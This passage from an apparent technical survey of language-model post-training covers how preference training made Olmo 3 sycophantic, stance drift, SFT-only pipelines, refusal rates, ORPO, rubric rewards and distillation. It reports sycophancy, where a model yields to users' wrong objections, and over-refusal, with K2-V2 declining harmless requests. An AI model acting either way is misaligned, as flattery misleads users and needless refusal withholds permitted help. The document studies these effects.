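The formula also helps explain how Olmo 3 became more than twice as sycophantic as Qwen3 32B. DPO trained Olmo on the difference between the two teachers and pushed it past the better teacher, as happened with bold headings in the delta-learning experiment. Additional SFT on the chosen responses alone raised Olmo's sycophancy rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from contrasts raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

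Reading the pairs would not have revealed the sycophancy. Only 4% involved conversations of several turns, and only 11 examples had a user correcting a fact. A language-model judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed the user's position, so the pairs appeared to discourage agreement slightly. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, based on the model's activations, did not reduce sycophancy.

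Reversing the Qwen pairs, so that the smaller model's responses were the chosen ones, lowered Olmo's rate to 0.6%. But accuracy on the full question set fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model often failed to give a readable answer within the length limit, so this is not a practical remedy. Drawing responses from many models seems safer. When Olmo was trained only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged from a varied pool of models, its rate was 21.1%, compared with 35% or more on the Qwen pairs alone.

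The rise in sycophancy after DPO also depends on how the user objects. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, Olmo gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The SFT model was already about as sycophantic as it could be on that version of the test, and DPO barely changed that.

### Stances on contested questions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked another aspect of a model's manner, the positions it takes on questions such as whether a country should stop immigration. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, neutral toward or opposing the topic. They defined the drift for each stance as the change in its average probability between the start and end of a training stage.

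SFT moved the stances early and in line with its data. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral response on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca instead barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.15. Neither dataset was assembled to teach opinions, but 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive.

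Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO with two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, which fits many of the results but not all. On climate change, training with UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, both more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. DPO changed support by only 0.01, although some neutral responses became opposing ones.

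The researchers suspected that ordinary preference pairs moved stances so little because the two responses usually took the same stance and differed mainly in style. To test this, they had a language model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting response was labeled as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. Pairs that differ in stance can therefore change what SFT taught, but the result depends on the algorithm and on how likely the SFT model already was to take that stance.

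### How far the pairs decide the direction

Preference training can make a model more or less sycophantic depending on the responses in the pairs, and it has no built-in tendency either way. The cleanest test is Tulu 3 8B. DPO on its original preference data lowered sycophantic agreement from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues used the same SFT model and prompts but generated the responses with Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO then raised the rate to 27.0%.

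When judging the content of training data, a developer has to consider who wrote the responses and what the data omits. A difference between two teachers can be too faint to see in any single pair. General pairs and arithmetic problems both reduced refusals in the small OLMo models, though neither was intended to. Including refusals and matching harmless requests in the later stages is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome. In the Arabic study, pairs of both kinds made Llama 3 refuse more and the other models refuse less. The developer still has to measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests after each stage, and return to an earlier checkpoint or change the data if the balance has worsened.

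## Released pipelines that keep, drop or replace the preference stage

An experiment can isolate the preference stage, but a developer releasing a model must choose a whole pipeline, and developers have chosen quite differently. Some stop after SFT. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence that was trained this way. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also describes SFT alone for Nous Research's models, which have up to 405 billion parameters.

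Other pipelines keep preference pairs. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at the Chinese video site Bilibili, and *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes two rounds of DPO. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained with DPO and then reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek instead used a language model to judge responses by written criteria, followed by a form of distillation.

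The table shows what followed SFT in each case. "No" means that the developers describe no such stage.

| Model | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning scored by a model | RLVR | On-policy distillation | Undisclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K2-V2 | No | No | No | No | Little, since the training data is public |
| Hermes 4 | No | No | No | No | Some of the models that wrote the reasoning |
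| Index-1.9B-Chat | Yes | No | No | No | Number of pairs for each purpose |
| Motif 2.6B | Yes | No | No | No | Number of pairs left after filtering |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Little, since the training data is public |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Source of the SFT data, form of the human annotations |

These six are all open releases, and they don't represent the whole field. The K2 team complains that the details of frontier models have become "black boxes". For most commercial systems, nobody outside the company knows enough to fill in a row.

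### Format and chat quality after SFT alone

The K2 team trained on about 10 million documents, in which roughly 10 billion tokens counted toward the loss. LIMA's whole dataset had 750,000 tokens. The finished K2 model can reason briefly or at length before it answers. The table gives scores from *K2-V2* on IFEval and on Arena-Hard 2.0, a chat test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Cells with three scores show low, medium and high reasoning effort, in that order.

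| Model | IFEval | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K2-V2 (SFT only) | 73.2 / 82.7 / 90.0 | 32.8 / 48.6 / 62.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.3 / 87.3 / 86.8 | 73.3 / 84.0 / 92.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B after SFT | 80.1 | 11.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, finished | 88.7 | 25.8 |

At high reasoning effort, K2-V2 beat gpt-oss-120b by about three points on IFEval but trailed it by 30 points on chat. This matches the experiments in which preference stages improved chat quality far more than format, although the two models also differ in size, pretraining and much else. Changing only the reasoning effort moved K2-V2's IFEval score by 17 points, about twice the largest gain that DPO gave any Tulu or Olmo model. A comparison between pipelines can therefore be very misleading if one model reasons for longer than the other.

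Hermes 4 did less well on format. Teknium and colleagues built its 14-billion-parameter version on Qwen3 14B, which allows a comparison with Qwen's own chat model of the same size. With reasoning on, Hermes scored 74.8 on IFEval under loose scoring and Qwen scored 91.6. Their chat scores were much closer, at 83.0 and 87.8 on an older version of Arena-Hard. Hermes's training data even included IFEval-style constraints. The team ran about 1,000 checking programs over generated responses and kept the ones that passed, using the kind of check that supplies the reward in RLVR to filter SFT data instead. Since K2-V2 scored 90, the IFEval gap probably has more to do with the data than with any limit of SFT.

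The 14-billion-parameter Hermes also had trouble stopping, which is about the most basic part of the format. On 60% of coding problems it was still reasoning when it reached its limit of 40,960 tokens. Teknium and colleagues fixed this with a second, very narrow round of SFT:

1. They had the model write its own reasoning.
2. They cut the reasoning off at 30,000 tokens by inserting the marker that closes it.
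3. They masked everything in these examples except that marker and the end marker, so that the model learned when to stop and nothing else.

Afterwards the model overran on 0.1% of the coding problems, and its score on them rose from 28.6 to 42.5. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.7 to 46.8. The model generated the training text itself, so this is SFT with on-policy data and no judge.

### Opposite refusal habits

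K2-V2 refuses too many harmless requests. Its developers built the safety examples from four collections of harmful questions and added disguised versions, some in Morse code and some preceded by a known jailbreak prompt. *K2-V2* reports that the model gave the desired response to 86.4% of 14,700 test prompts. But it scored only 0.11 out of 1 on OR-Bench, whose prompts sound risky but are harmless ("How to kill a python program"). The overall figure is also somewhat inflated, because one collection, Do-Not-Answer, supplied both training questions and test prompts.

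Hermes 4 refuses very little, by design. Teknium and colleagues wrote 166 prompts of kinds that leading models usually decline, and scored models by how often they answered, except in three categories, including suicide and self-harm, where they gave the point for refusing. The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1 and GPT-5 scored 11.3. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) had already contrasted their models with commercial ones that may refuse "on moral grounds", and Hermes 4 reuses much of the Hermes 3 data.

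SFT alone thus produced one model that refuses harmless questions about Python and another that answers most of the requests its competitors refuse. The K2 team does not describe any harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones among its safety examples. Such contrast examples reduced over-refusal in other models, so they are the obvious thing to try before adding a preference stage.

### What a student inherits

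Both SFT-only models learned from other models' outputs, so they may reflect any preference training those models had. gpt-oss-120b generated most of the answers in K2-V2's fine-tuning data, and some of the reasoning in the Hermes 4 data came from DeepSeek-R1.

The SFT loss shows how a student can inherit preferences. Let $\pi_T$ be the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Averaged over the teacher's responses to a prompt, the student's loss is

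$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The entropy of the teacher's responses, $H(\pi_T)$, doesn't depend on the student, so the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. In the ideal case from the derivation of DPO, preference training multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. A student that exactly matches a teacher trained this way has the same factor in its probabilities, and so the same preferences.

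In practice, student models imitate their teachers imperfectly, and only on the kinds of prompt in their training data. DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.7 on the Hermes refusal test, where a higher score means fewer refusals, while the largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1. Hermes did not acquire R1's readiness to refuse along with whatever it learned from R1's reasoning.

Some inherited habits are easy to spot. The K2 team noticed that gpt-oss occasionally wrote phrases like "Now to answer as ChatGPT" in its reasoning, and removed them by searching for the words. A word search can't find habits with no fixed wording, such as giving in when a user objects.

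### What Index and Motif use pairs for

Li and colleagues give the clearest reasons for keeping a preference stage. They made more than 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. A writing prompt seldom has one best answer, so they wanted the model to learn a standard of quality instead of copying a single text. For constraints such as length, a pair can show what counts as a violation. More generally, they claim that preference learning helps most where the criteria are "discriminative rather than enumerable", meaning that a judge can tell good from bad but can't list what makes the difference.

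Their own scores support this only weakly. They rated the model before and after DPO on just over 300 prompts, with a maximum score of 3.

| Category | After SFT | After DPO | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 2.469 | 2.593 | +0.124 |
| Open questions | 2.695 | 2.735 | +0.040 |
| Instruction following | 2.143 | 2.178 | +0.035 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.951 | 1.963 | +0.012 |
| Knowledge | 2.218 | 2.123 | −0.095 |

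Li and colleagues describe knowledge and reasoning as essentially unchanged. If a drop of 0.095 counts as no change, then so does a gain of 0.040, and only the gain in writing is left. With around 60 prompts per category, even that could be luck. (The model is probably a good deal older than the July 2026 report, which compares it only with models from 2024 or earlier.)

Their finding about safety pairs is more useful, although they give no figures for it. They first used refusals written by people as the chosen responses and the SFT model's own answers as the rejected ones. The model then refused too often and lost other abilities. They switched to refusals that the SFT model wrote when prompted to refuse by a system message, and report that the side effects went away.

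Their explanation is that human refusals have high perplexity, meaning the model assigns their wording low probability. Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens. Its log-probability is about −120 at a perplexity of 20 and about −44 at a perplexity of 3. When humans wrote the refusals, the two responses in a pair differed in authorship as well as in whether they refused. DPO could reduce the loss by favouring the human phrasing everywhere, much as Olmo 3 learned sycophancy from a difference between its two teachers. Refusals written by the model itself leave less difference in phrasing to learn.

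*Motif 2.6B Technical Report* describes reducing the cost of preference pairs by using public datasets. The model's developers used the Tulu 3 preference data for the first round of DPO and two other datasets for the second. They also tried KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. They preferred DPO but published no numbers for that comparison.

### ORPO: pairs without a separate stage

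ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne) uses preference pairs during SFT by adding a penalty to the loss. The formula given earlier for this penalty simplifies to $\lambda \log(1 + 1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the odds of the chosen response divided by the odds of the rejected one. The penalty is small when the chosen response has much higher odds than the rejected one. The numbers below are illustrative, and $P$ is again the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities.

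| State of the model | Chosen $P$ | Rejected $P$ | SFT loss per token | Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Both responses more probable | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Only the chosen one more probable | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

SFT can't distinguish the last two rows, and the penalty can. ORPO also needs no frozen reference model, which saves memory.

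ORPO removes a training run, but someone still has to produce the comparisons. None of the six pipelines in the table uses it.

### Rewards from a written rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. It lets a language model score one response at a time, so nobody has to compare two. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents to write reports, sets out a typical version. A judge model marks the response from 0 to 4 on each criterion $k$, and dividing by 4 gives a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1. The reward is the weighted average

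$$R_{\text{rubric}}(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a town wants a report on whether to buy electric buses, and the model writes two versions.

| Criterion | Weight | Marks for A | Marks for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compares purchase and running costs | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Discusses range in cold weather | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ends with a recommendation | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Rubric reward** | | **0.83** | **0.75** |

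GRPO then makes A more probable and B less probable. It does this by comparing their rewards, without requiring the judge to choose between the two reports.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the rubric score makes up half of the total reward, format and citations a fifth each, and use of the search tool a tenth. If both reports got full marks on everything except the rubric, report A would beat report B by 0.92 to 0.88. If A then got nothing for format, it would drop to 0.72 and lose. Whoever sets the weights has to judge how much each part matters.

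For tasks that a program can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using rubrics in place of a conventional reward model. The network being trained also judges the answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this needs only a minimal set of human annotations. It does not say whether the annotations were scores, comparisons or something else, so some preference data may remain.

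A model that judges its own work could also come to reward its own habits. Teknium and colleagues worried about this when they had a model review the Hermes 4 training data, so they always used a judge with different weights from the model that wrote the answers. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with self-judging, but its description of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge.

Li and colleagues make the opposite assumption from DeepSeek about whether anyone can write down what makes a piece of writing good. If a rubric can capture most of it, preference pairs lose their best remaining use. Neither team compared the two methods directly, so the question is still open.

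### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation has the student write and the teacher correct.

1. The student generates a response to a prompt.
2. At each position, the teacher reads the student's text so far and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at that position toward the teacher's.

DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers. DeepSeek made each one from the base model by SFT and then reinforcement learning, for a field such as mathematics, coding or instruction following. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss for merging them into one student as

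$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The student now comes first inside the KL term, whereas in the formula for SFT the teacher did. The average runs over what the student writes, so the loss is high wherever the student likes a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

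The pastry problem shows what this adds. The output so far is `{"total": `, the correct total is 694, and the schema requires a number. The student's probabilities come from the constrained decoding example, and the teacher's are invented.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Log of teacher's probability over student's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation mark | 0.6 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| 894 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −1.79 |
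| 694 | 0.1 | 0.90 | +2.20 |

Constrained decoding and a schema check could deal only with the quotation mark, not the wrong total. The teacher penalizes both errors at the tokens where they occur, whereas reinforcement learning would give one score for the whole response.

Many earlier systems used only the token the student sampled, with the last column as its reward. On average this gives the right signal (here −1.81, minus the KL divergence), but any single sample may be far from that average. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing all those probabilities for every teacher would take far too much space, so DeepSeek saves each teacher's last internal vectors and rebuilds the probabilities when needed.

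DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to replace a stage that trained one model on all kinds of task at once with reinforcement learning. Distillation requires a good teacher but no preference pairs. It passes on whatever the teacher learned, so if the rubric judge favored long answers, the specialists would learn to write them and the student would copy the specialists.

### What a developer's choice can prove

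K2-V2 scored 90.0 on IFEval without a preference stage of its own, which shows that a model does not need one to follow explicit constraints well.

Developers' use of a stage is weak evidence that it is necessary. Motif's developers could download their preference pairs, so keeping the stage took little extra work whether or not it helped. Li and colleagues compared their model before and after DPO, but not with a model that had received more SFT for the same effort. The K2 team left out later stages but did not argue that they are useless. It calls its SFT simple and presents the model as a promising candidate for reinforcement learning.

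The lack of a preference stage is also weak evidence that a model doesn't need one, because the stage's effects can enter through the SFT data. Li and colleagues used a reward model to help cut more than ten million SFT examples to fewer than 100,000, so the reward model had influenced their model before DPO began. The Motif team also filtered synthetic SFT data with a reward model. For Hermes 4, a language model graded generated answers on style and tone, among other things, and the team discarded those that never passed.

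Pretraining can likewise include instruction data that a table of pipelines would not list as SFT. K2-V2's pretraining data includes about 950 billion words of questions and answers from an instruction-tuned Mistral model. To measure the effect of such data, Li and colleagues finished pretraining twice from the same checkpoint, once on natural text and once with 7% instruction data mixed in. The mixture raised accuracy on GSM8K from 12.8% to 28.9% before any SFT stage.
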